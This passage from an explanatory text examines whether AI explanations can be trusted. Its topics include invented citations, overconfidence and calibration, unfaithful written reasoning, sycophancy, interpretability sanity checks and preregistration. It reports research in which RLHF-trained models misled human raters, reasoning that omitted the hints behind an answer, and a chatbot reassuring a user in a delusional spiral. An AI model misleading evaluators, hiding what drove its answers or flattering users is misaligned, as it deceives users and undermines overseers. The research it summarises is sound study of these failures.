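The maze experiments are the best evidence here that explanations can help, but mazes are an unusually favourable case because the picture contains every fact needed to judge the route, and anyone can recognize a line that goes through a wall. The mentoring reply, by contrast, left out the decisive date, and a reader would have needed some statistical knowledge to see why the date mattered. Vasconcelos notes that developers have few kinds of explanation that are much less work to verify than doing the task by hand, and suggests that they may need to build more.

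An AI analyst can also produce a report faster than most people could check it. Unless checking becomes faster too, readers will have to ignore a growing share of what they receive or accept it unchecked.

### Why references no longer show much care

Readers who can't properly check an explanation have long relied on signs that the writer was careful, such as correct terminology, tidy equations and a full list of references. These signs were useful because they took effort to produce. For example, a writer who listed forty accurate references had to find forty publications and had probably read some of them.

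A sign of care is informative only if careful writers show it more often than careless ones. Suppose half of all reports are careful, and 90% of the careful ones have a full, correctly formatted list of references. If only 30% of careless reports have such a list, then 75% of the reports with one are careful. If AI raises that 30% to 90%, the share falls to 50%, the same as among all reports, so the list no longer helps the reader identify careful ones.

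References are also unusually easy to verify, so researchers can measure how often they are false. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint archives and PubMed Central, a collection of published biomedical articles. They searched for each title in large databases of academic work, then looked on Google Scholar for any they hadn't found. Some real references always fail such a search because they contain typing errors or cite obscure publications, so the researchers measured how much the failure rate had risen since before language models came into wide use, and attributed the increase to invented references.

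By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, which hosts mainly physics, mathematics and computer science, and 0.21% on bioRxiv, which hosts biology. It was 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, an archive for social science and law. Assuming the trend continued to the end of the year, Zhao and colleagues estimate that papers in the four collections cited 146,932 nonexistent works in 2025.

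Nearly all references still point to real publications, and most of the increase in invented ones came from papers that had only a few among many real references. A reader who looks up three references at random and finds all three can easily miss the invented ones. The rise was also larger in fields and papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing. This correlation doesn't prove that AI caused the rise, but it is hard to think of another reason why so many authors would suddenly start citing nonexistent papers.

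Professional checks caught only some of the nonexistent references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. They also checked the journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had untraceable references, and found that 85.3% of those references were still there. Some invented works now have entries on Google Scholar because other papers cite them, so a quick search may wrongly suggest that they exist.

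The audit looked only for titles that don't exist. Zhao and colleagues believe that writers more often cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't support, and that this is harder to detect. Software can look up a title in seconds, but someone has to read and understand a paper to find out whether it supports a claim. If the mentoring reply had cited a real study of mentoring and organizational commitment, the citation would have passed a reference check, and the 200 people who left before July would still have been in the wrong group.

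## Why does an AI sound sure when it is wrong and agree with its user?

A reader who can't check an AI's explanation may go by how sure the AI sounds, or ask it whether she is right. Neither is reliable, because developers train and test language models in ways that reward confident answers, and the models tend to give a user's opinion too much weight.

### Why guessing pays

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers make it more useful, partly by rewarding good answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that both stages contribute to confident errors.

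Pretraining produces errors even if all the training text is true. A model can learn spelling because spelling follows patterns, but nothing about a person's name predicts their birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

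Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests give no credit for that. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave none. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four choices each, and a model can answer 60 correctly. It scores 60 if it says "I don't know" to the other 40, but guessing gets it about ten more right, for a score of about 70. A developer comparing scores will therefore prefer the model that guesses.

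They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and taking off t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, then

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer costs one point. The guesser in the example would then score 60 + 10 − 30 = 40, and the model that admitted ignorance would still score 60.

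This argument is a better explanation of why models guess than of why they sound sure. On a multiple-choice test, "probably B" earns the same mark as "definitely B", so the test doesn't reward a confident tone. The argument also doesn't show how many errors a different scoring rule would prevent.

### Learning to be convincing

The confident tone probably owes more to training on human approval. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. When they can't tell which of two answers is right, they rate a wrong answer that sounds right as highly as a correct one.

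In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues had people judge a model's answers to hard reading and programming questions under time pressure, before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The training made people more likely to approve wrong answers, but it didn't make the model better at the tasks. The models are now old, and the questions were deliberately hard to check in the time allowed. But many users who ask for a technical explanation also have trouble checking the answer.

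### How well does stated confidence match accuracy?

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of statements that prove correct. Researchers often assess it with the Brier score, which is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four choices and honestly states a confidence of 25% can expect a score of

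0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 new four-choice questions. Some were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. The human figure comes from one person with a minute per question, and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Still, the results show that a model doesn't have to be badly overconfident.

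Some newer models are still overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. It gave nearly all its answers a confidence of at least 90%, so a user couldn't have used its stated confidence to pick out the wrong ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the plain version of the task and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

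The gap can be much larger on research problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two sessions. The model then worked on them for up to three weeks. After the researchers removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The model's forecasts implied it would solve about 54 of these, but it solved nine.

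| Model's forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

Some of this gap comes from how the model chose the problems. A list of problems with high forecasts will include many whose forecasts are too high, just as the best of the 20 tutoring trials overstated the effect on exam marks. But selection alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 10% and 62%.

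The forecasts were more useful for ranking the problems. The model solved four of the 17 problems it gave itself at least a 75% chance of solving, and five of the other 70. This advantage is uncertain because there were only nine successes, several of them on closely related problems.

Users rarely ask an AI for its confidence as a percentage, so they mostly have to judge it by the wording of the answer. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download. They asked each question in full and again with a crucial detail missing, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer in about a third of the incomplete cases and answered the rest.

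Three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% versus 40%), so a hedge is a reason for suspicion. But with 40% of unhedged answers wrong, there is little reason to trust an answer just because it has no hedge. The researchers had told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging.

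### Does the written reasoning show how the model got its answer?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning might show the real grounds for their confidence. Researchers can test whether it is faithful by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful account of its reasoning should mention the hint.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions a hint that changed its answer. They used multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, such as a remark that an expert favours a certain answer. When a hint had led the model to switch to the suggested answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. In the remaining cases, the reasoning justified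 the answer in some other way.

Both models date from early 2025, so these percentages may not apply to current ones. *Lie to Me* (2026) criticizes earlier studies of this kind for testing at most two to four models each, and extends the method to many more open-weight ones. Whatever the percentages, written reasoning is text that the model has learned to produce, just like the answer, and nothing guarantees that it lists everything that affected the answer. It can still help a reader find a mistake in a calculation. But if a user mentions her favourite hypothesis and the reasoning never refers to it, she can't conclude that mentioning it had no effect on the answer.

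### Agents that disregard their own experiments

An AI agent that runs experiments can also fail to use what it finds. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, tested agents in eight scientific domains, mostly in chemistry and materials science. In one task, the agent had to identify the metal ions in a simulated solution by adding reagents, doing flame tests and watching for colour changes. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of runs. According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, the sample covered 619 tasks.

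In 68% of the runs, the agent obtained a result at least once and carried on without using it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. The agent changed its mind in response to contrary evidence in only 26% of the runs.

These figures sound worse than they are. The 26% is a share of all runs, including any in which the agent's first hypothesis was right and needed no revision. Ignored results were most common, at 82%, in tasks that mainly required following a known procedure, where ignoring a result may do no harm. The figure was 60% in tasks that required testing hypotheses, but it is hard to say how unusual that is without a comparable figure for human chemists. The labels also depend on the agents' written reasoning, so an agent that used a result without mentioning it would appear to have ignored it.

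The agents' scores don't depend on those labels. On the hardest versions of two tasks, identifying ions and working out the structure of a molecule, even the best agent scored below 60%. Giving an agent the first steps of a successful run didn't help with these tasks. Agents improved only when the researchers supplied nearly the whole solution. The three models tested, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, are older than today's leading models, so newer ones may behave differently.

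### Where the habit of agreeing comes from

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to favour what its user appears to believe or want. The usual explanation is that models are trained on human approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) note in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that people, and the models that learn to predict their ratings, give higher ratings to answers that affirm the user.

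That can't fully explain the habit, because it usually appears earlier. Huang and Cai (2026, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*) examined 741 saved versions of open models from 30 training histories. They gave each version a short moral story, such as one about someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, and a verdict presented as the model's own. The user then disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict.

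At the end of the first stage of pretraining, disagreement reversed the OLMo-3 7B model's verdict 24 percentage points more often than a neutral remark did. The difference rose to 59 points soon after the developers added training text with instructions and responses. Across 29 of the histories, post-training then raised or lowered the difference by a median of 11 points.

Post-training mattered more for which questions a model gave way on. Two models developed from the same pretrained model often gave way on different questions, even when their averages were similar. A user therefore can't tell from a low average whether the model will give way on her question. The study covers only open models, so it doesn't rule out approval training as a cause of this behavior in commercial systems.

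### When moving towards the user is reasonable

A model should sometimes change its answer because of what a user tells it. If she says her local library now closes at six, she is probably a better source than the model. Shapira and colleagues argue that sycophancy is this useful updating taken too far, so that the model gives the user's word too much weight.

Researchers took questions that four recent models could answer correctly and added a claim that supported a wrong answer. The models often adopted the wrong answer, and they did so more often when the claim came from an expert or a reference work than when it came from the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt described it as more accurate. It made little difference whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer.

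If the models were only trying to please, the private grader should have made a difference. The result doesn't rule out approval training as a cause, though, because a habit learned from human ratings could persist when no user will see the answer. The models also followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, which suggests that they give the user's claims some extra weight.

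Reducing sycophancy can make a model too resistant to correction. In another comparison, half of the suggestions corrected a mistake the model had made. Claude Opus 5 looked far less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 5, adopting the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Sonnet 5. But when the suggestion came from a trustworthy source, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5. Instructions to resist the user also made models less likely to accept good corrections.

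### Changing the facts or only the tone

The studies of AI analysts found that a user can often steer an analysis by asking for a result. Balani and Panda (2026) looked at a later step in *Reporting Under Pressure*, when the statistics are fixed and the model only describes them. They wrote four summaries of results. One reported a real effect, and another reported an apparent effect that disappeared after a check for response length. The other two reported no effect, one from a study large enough to be informative and one from a study too small to settle the question.

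Balani and Panda gave the model each summary with four requests: a neutral one, one for complete honesty, one for the strongest positive case and one for brutal criticism. They collected 30 reports for each combination of summary and request. An AI judge decided whether each report's main factual claim was wrong and whether its tone was more positive or negative than the data justified. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of reports with a wrong main claim, and the second is the share with a slanted tone.

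| Data | Neutral | Honest | Positive case | Brutal criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% / 0% | 0% / 10% | 3% / 47% | 97% / 100% |
| Effect that fails a check | 0% / 7% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 13% | 0% / 83% |
| No effect, large study | 0% / 0% | 0% / 7% | 0% / 90% | 7% / 100% |
| No effect, small study | 3% / 3% | 13% / 7% | 100% / 97% | 70% / 100% |

Tone changed in many more cells than facts did. A reader who sees only an enthusiastic or scathing report may get the wrong impression even if every claim in it is right. Asking for brutal criticism isn't a safe way to get the truth, because it led the model to dismiss a real effect in 29 of 30 reports.

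The 100% in the bottom row is less clear. Most of these reports treated the small study as good evidence that there was no effect, which the judge counted as a factual error. A sycophantic model would have claimed a positive effect. Balani and Panda call their second measure "tone-only", meaning that the facts stayed right, but the judge often marked the same report for both a factual error and a change of tone, so the measure is better read as a change of tone, with or without factual errors. They don't name the model, and they used only one summary of each kind, so the pattern may partly reflect those four texts.

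### How a person and a model convince each other

Suppose a user proposes a theory, and the model agrees and puts it into equations. This makes her more confident, so she states the theory more firmly. The model's next reply responds to her firmer claim and to its own earlier agreement, which is still in the conversation. Both now sound surer, although neither has new evidence. She is like Wason's participants, who kept hearing "yes" to triples that could only get a "yes".

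The LessWrong post *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* (2025), by eggsyntax, describes people who came to believe they had made a major discovery while working with an LLM. Typically the conversation was long or the model had its memory feature switched on, and the person had published no peer-reviewed research in the field. The theory often combined several fields and used words like "quantum" and "recursive". Sometimes the model told the person that having doubts showed the theory was right. These signs come from one writer's experience of such cases, and some would also fit a sound project.

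The New York Times reported the best-known case in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (2025). Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, asked ChatGPT a question about pi and kept talking with it for about 300 hours over three weeks. He became convinced that he and ChatGPT had found a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet, and he tried to warn the authorities. He asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether this was real, and each answer reassured him. He finally described the idea to Google's Gemini, which rated the chance that it was true as close to zero.

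Gemini probably did better because it hadn't seen the conversation. When the reporters had Gemini and Claude continue from various points in Brooks's transcript, both models encouraged him much as ChatGPT had.

Bayes' rule shows how little such reassurance is worth. Suppose 1% of ambitious amateur theories are sound, and an adviser endorses 95% of the sound ones and 85% of the unsound ones. These figures are invented, but they describe an adviser who nearly always says yes. Of 1,000 theories, 10 are sound, and the adviser endorses 9.5 of them on average. It also endorses 841.5 of the 990 unsound ones. The probability that an endorsed theory is sound is therefore

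9.5 / (9.5 + 841.5) = 1.1%

The endorsement has raised the probability from 1% to about 1.1%. An adviser that endorsed only 5% of unsound theories would have raised it to 16%. The first adviser's praise is very weak evidence because it praises almost everything. Its criticism is stronger evidence, since a rejection would lower the probability to about 0.3%.

Asking again doesn't help much either. Fifty endorsements from the first adviser would raise the probability from 1% to 72% if they were independent, but Brooks's 50 answers were far from independent. They came from the same model, mostly with the same conversation as input. If the first answer was yes because of what he had already written, the others probably were too.

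For this reason, eggsyntax advises people to show the idea to a different model with its memory off, without saying whose idea it is. eggsyntax also advises them to decide how much weight to give the answer before reading it, and not to take any criticism back to the first model, which may persuade them to dismiss it.

### When the idea is real

Dismissing all AI-assisted ideas would mean discarding some sound ones. The post makes this point in reply to readers who mocked any use of AI in science. Several AI-generated discoveries have since held up under checking, such as GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's solutions to nine conjectures.

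The model's confidence alone couldn't have identified those nine. The model tended to give them higher forecasts, but it also gave at least a 70% chance to 20 problems it didn't solve, including the one it was most confident about. Khaitan and colleagues report that it repeatedly mistook a plausible first step for a full proof. The nine stood out because they passed a test outside the conversation that they could have failed. The researchers had each proof written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step and rejects invalid ones, however confident the model or its user is.

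Even this check has limits. Some of the proofs assume certain geometric facts because Lean's library doesn't yet contain them. Two of the model's answers were correct only because the question as written left out a condition, so they didn't solve the problem the mathematicians had in mind. Five of the problems on the original list of open conjectures already had published solutions. A person had to compare each statement with the original question to see whether the result was the one people wanted, and search the literature to see whether it was new.

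Outside mathematics, the test usually has to be a prediction that could turn out wrong. The post asks for a specific, quantitative hypothesis and an experiment. One commenter objected that this would exclude much real science, including observational studies and new explanations of known results. The objection is fair, but an explanation of known results can still be wrong about them. Someone with a new theory of planetary motion can calculate where Mars was on a hundred past nights and compare the answers with the records. A model's agreement can't make up for a theory being too vague to give a position.

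## Can explanations of how an AI model works be patterns in noise?

### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. The scanner records a signal from each small block of space inside it, called a voxel. The researchers tested 8,064 voxels for a difference between the periods with and without photographs, using a threshold of p < 0.001. Sixteen voxels passed, and several formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

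If there is no effect anywhere, about 8,064 × 0.001 = 8 voxels should pass a threshold of 0.001 by chance. Sixteen is twice that, but neighbouring voxels give similar readings, partly because the researchers had smoothed the images. False positives therefore come in groups, and their number varies a lot. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxel was significant, even at a relaxed threshold of 0.25.

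Every major brain-imaging program already offered such a correction, but many researchers didn't use it. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues reported that 26% of the 260 relevant papers in the journal NeuroImage for 2008 didn't use it. At one conference poster session, 33 of 42 researchers hadn't used it.

Many readers misunderstood the study. Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People* mentions bloggers who concluded that the fish was still thinking or had a soul. Others still cite the study as proof that brain scans are unreliable. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, partly blame the journal paper's only figure, which shows the voxels before the correction. The fact that none were left afterwards is stated only in the text. The original data are now missing, but a scan of a second dead salmon gave the same result.

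### Looking inside a network

A model's written reasoning may leave out what affected its answer, so researchers in a field called interpretability study its internal computations instead. A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers using weights, which are values set during training, and produces results called activations. Interpretability researchers try to explain the network's behaviour from its weights and activations, for example by finding out whether a medical network's output depends on the tumour in a scan or on the hospital's label in the corner.

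A network with random weights can serve as a control, like the dead salmon. It has the same layers as a trained network but has learned nothing, so if a method finds learned behaviour in it, the finding is false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which popular methods produced plausible explanations of such networks.

### Heat maps

Feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it affects the output. For a picture, the scores make a heat map called a saliency map. Suppose a tiny network multiplies the brightness of one pixel by a weight of 3 and another by a weight of 1, then adds the results. A simple attribution method gives the pixels scores of 3 and 1, because the output rises by those amounts when each pixel alone gets one unit brighter. If the weights change, the scores should change too.

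Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this requirement into a test. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer, and compared the saliency maps before and after. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM were two of the methods that failed, because their maps did not depend on what the network had learned. Such maps can still look convincing. If a method only traced edges, it would outline the bird in a photograph, and a person who expected the network to rely on the bird would accept the outline as an explanation.

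*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the choice of pictures can distort the test. If a picture contains only one object, the maps for a trained and a random network may both highlight it. The researchers made pictures with several objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. The researchers still agreed that a method is no use for explaining a model if the method's output doesn't depend on the model.

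### Probes

A probe is a simple statistical model that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations. If a probe can distinguish favourable from unfavourable film reviews using the activations in layer 6, a researcher may conclude that the network has learned to represent sentiment in that layer.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tests this kind of conclusion on BERT, an older language model. The researchers trained probes on sentences from film reviews, using the real BERT and 100 copies with random weights, and scored them on sentences left out of the training. They then calculated

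p = (1 + random networks that do at least as well) / (1 + random networks tested)

If seven of the 100 random copies matched the real network, for example, p would be 8/101, or about 0.08.

Every layer of the trained BERT easily beat random guessing, but none was significantly better than the random copies. When the probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers beat the copies. Even that result cannot pass a Bonferroni correction for testing all 12 layers, which requires a p-value of about 0.004. With 100 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Reaching 0.004 would take at least 239 copies.

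A third test used place names and a small language model, Pythia-160m. The researchers kept the vectors (lists of numbers) that the trained model uses to represent words, and randomized only the layers that process them. A probe accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude from the word vectors alone, and still accounted for about 38% after the last random layer. It did slightly better with the trained layers than with the random ones, and by the last layer the difference was far too large to be chance. So the model had learned some geography in its layers, but much of the geographic information was already in the word vectors.

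The probes worked on new sentences, so they had found a signal by the definition used earlier, unlike the salmon's 16 voxels, which were a pattern in noise. A review containing "awful" enters the network as different numbers from one containing "superb", and random layers scramble those numbers in a consistent way, so a probe can still tell the reviews apart. The mistake is to conclude that the network learned the difference. The mentoring report similarly attributed a real gap between employees to the programme. Correcting for multiple tests or collecting more data can't fix this kind of error.

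### Sparse autoencoders

A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes activations hard to read. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a very large dictionary:

activations ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a pattern, usually called a feature, and each z is how strongly that feature is present. Nearly all the z's are zero for any given input. Researchers then ask a language model to read passages in which a feature is active and describe what they have in common, such as "legal terms". They score the description by how well a language model can use it to predict where the feature is active. Many researchers have taken high scores as a sign that the autoencoder has found concepts the network uses.

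In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on randomized versions of them. In the largest model, the automated interpretability scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped. The scores differed more in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding that they could distinguish trained from random one-layer networks.

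When Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that the high scores for ordinary random networks depend on each word entering as the same numbers every time. An autoencoder can then give a rare word such as "serendipitous" its own feature, which a language model can easily describe correctly. Features from random networks did tend to respond to only one or a few words. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as features for more abstract concepts would, but the scores don't measure this difference.

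Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and made part of the autoencoder random instead. In one version, for example, they fixed the dictionary of patterns at random values and let the autoencoder learn only when to use each one. On standard tests, the partly random autoencoders did nearly as well as fully trained ones:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
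|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in activations reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Score for descriptions of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Matching single features to known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The comparison with the dead salmon is imperfect because these autoencoders were only partly random. The version that matched the trained ones on descriptions could move each pattern up to about 37 degrees from its random starting direction, which leaves a lot of room to learn in a space with thousands of dimensions.

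Korznikov and colleagues' other experiment is more telling because they knew which features the autoencoders should find. They built artificial activations from 3,200 features of their own, some common and some rare, and trained four designs of autoencoder on them. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, the fourth design recovered 99.9% and the others almost none. A researcher who checked only how well the autoencoders reproduced the activations could have missed how few features most of the designs recovered.

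### Hot water from a cold boiler

Suppose a plumber's thermometer shows that the water coming out of a boiler is hot, and he concludes that the boiler heated it. He switches the boiler off, and the water still comes out hot. The thermometer was accurate, but the water was already hot when it went in.

Heap and colleagues make much the same point about their own results. A random network may preserve patterns in its input, or even strengthen them, and an autoencoder may describe those patterns faithfully. They don't claim to know whether the network preserves the patterns or strengthens them. An earlier study of chess found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight fork doesn't enter the network as a distinctive word. A method that fails a random-network test can still be useful, but its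 score isn't evidence that the network learned anything.

The comparison also has to match the claim. Randomizing every weight tests whether training made any difference. Randomizing everything except the word vectors, as in the test with place names, tests whether the later layers added anything.

### Treating an explanation as an estimate

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, like the estimated effect of a drug. Researchers would state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure mistakes. Then

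error of an explanation = average gap between its answers and the network's

They would report this error and its uncertainty, and compare the result with alternatives such as a random or partly trained network. They would also check whether other explanations fit the evidence equally well. If several do, they should report all of them.

The paper illustrates the last point with a tiny network. Its input is 0 or 1, two units called A and B each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher who switches off B finds that the network still works, and concludes that A produces the output. A colleague who switches off A concludes that B does. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple.

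Forcing one unit to take a value settles the question:

| Input | Intervention | Actual output | "Only A matters" predicts | "Only B matters" predicts | "Both matter" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Force A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | Force B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Real networks contain backups of this kind too. Researchers sometimes switch off a part that seemed essential and find that other parts compensate.

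The paper acknowledges most of the proposal's limits. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the rival explanations. A researcher can also choose questions that favour the explanation she likes, and the proposal only makes that choice visible. It also isn't meant for exploratory work. But the comparisons needn't take much computation, since many require no retraining.

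### Testing an explanation on new prompts

In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small networks and asked it what each had been trained to do. Kundu wrote the grading rules before each experiment and included 10 untrained networks as a control. Claude recognized all 10 as untrained.

In one experiment, Kundu trained four networks on different control tasks, such as balancing a pole, and padded them so that they all had the same number of inputs and outputs. These happened to be the numbers normally used for a task called LunarLander, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 runs. It was right all seven times on the real LunarLander network, so a study of only that network and some untrained ones would have looked like a complete success. In every run on the pole-balancing network, Claude mistook matching pairs of outputs, which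 the padding had caused, for the lander's two side engines.

Another experiment tested whether Claude could locate a behaviour in a network. Kundu made three pairs of models from Google's Gemma 3 270M. One model in each pair learned to answer questions correctly, and the other learned to repeat whatever answer the user suggested. Claude had to identify the sycophantic model and where in the network the two differed. It picked one of the network's 72 attention heads, which draw information from earlier words in the text.

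Kundu then measured the named head on 200 prompts Claude had never seen. The head passed only if its attention to the user's suggestion was at least twice as high in the sycophantic model as in the honest one, and at least 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. In half of the runs, Claude also had a tool that showed each head's attention on prompts Claude wrote.

| What Claude could use | Picked the sycophantic model | Named a head that passed |
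|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Weights and attention tool | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

With the tool, Claude's explanation passed a test it could easily have failed. The heads it named ranked first or second of the 72 for this difference in attention. Without the tool, Claude identified the right model every time, but the heads it named failed the test. That explanation may still be right, because Claude had argued from the weights that these heads copied answer labels such as "A" or "B" into the output, and a test of attention can't settle whether they do.

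The experiment was also small. Claude named the same head in both attempts on each pair, so the attempts weren't independent. If each pair counts once, three correct choices out of three would happen by luck one time in eight.

Passing the test doesn't show that the named head causes the sycophancy either. In the first pair, another head's attention differed even more between the two models. Kundu didn't switch any heads off to see whether the model stopped agreeing with the user. Even switching them off one at a time might not reveal the cause, if one head can take over from another.

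## What does fixing the analysis plan in advance achieve?

Kundu wrote the grading rules before running the tests, so Claude could have failed them. Preregistration applies the same idea to a whole study. Researchers publicly record their plan before the results can be known, which is meant to stop them from choosing an analysis because they like its result.

### A plan that binds

The school that wanted to know whether a homework app raised marks had 40 defensible analyses to choose from. Suppose it registers this plan:

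> We will test whether the app improves pupils' performance, adjusting for relevant differences between pupils.

The plan rules out none of the 40 analyses. "Performance" could mean any subject or the average of all four, and "relevant" could mean anything. An analyst who tries all 40 and reports the best has still followed the plan. If the app does nothing, choosing freely among the four subjects alone could raise the false-positive rate from 5% to as much as 19%.

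A binding version is longer:

> We will compare the June maths marks of this year's Year 8, who use the app, with those of last year's Year 8, who did not. We will exclude pupils who joined after September or missed the exam, and use linear regression to adjust for each pupil's maths mark from the previous June. We will conclude that the app helps only if the adjusted difference is positive and its two-sided p-value is below 0.05. We will label any other comparison as exploratory.

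One way to check a plan is to ask whether a stranger given the plan and the raw data would calculate the same number as the school. With the second version, she would. A good plan also has rules for foreseeable problems, such as which mark to use instead if more than a tenth of the pupils miss the exam. These rules let the analyst respond to the data without having a free choice. The school has to register the plan before June, because someone who has already seen the marks can choose a plan to fit them.

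### Accepting a study before its results exist

A registered report, unlike preregistration alone, prevents a journal from rejecting a study because it found nothing. According to *Registered Reports Guidelines*, reviewers assess the proposal before anyone collects data, when they can still ask for a larger sample or a better comparison. If the journal accepts the proposal, it agrees to publish the study whatever the outcome, as long as the researchers follow the plan. Reviewers then read the finished paper, including the results and their interpretation. The Transmitter's *Null and noteworthy reexamining registered reports* names Cortex as the first journal to accept registered reports, in 2013.

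### Fewer positive results

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%). All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had registered before publication on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database that requires researchers to name their main outcome.

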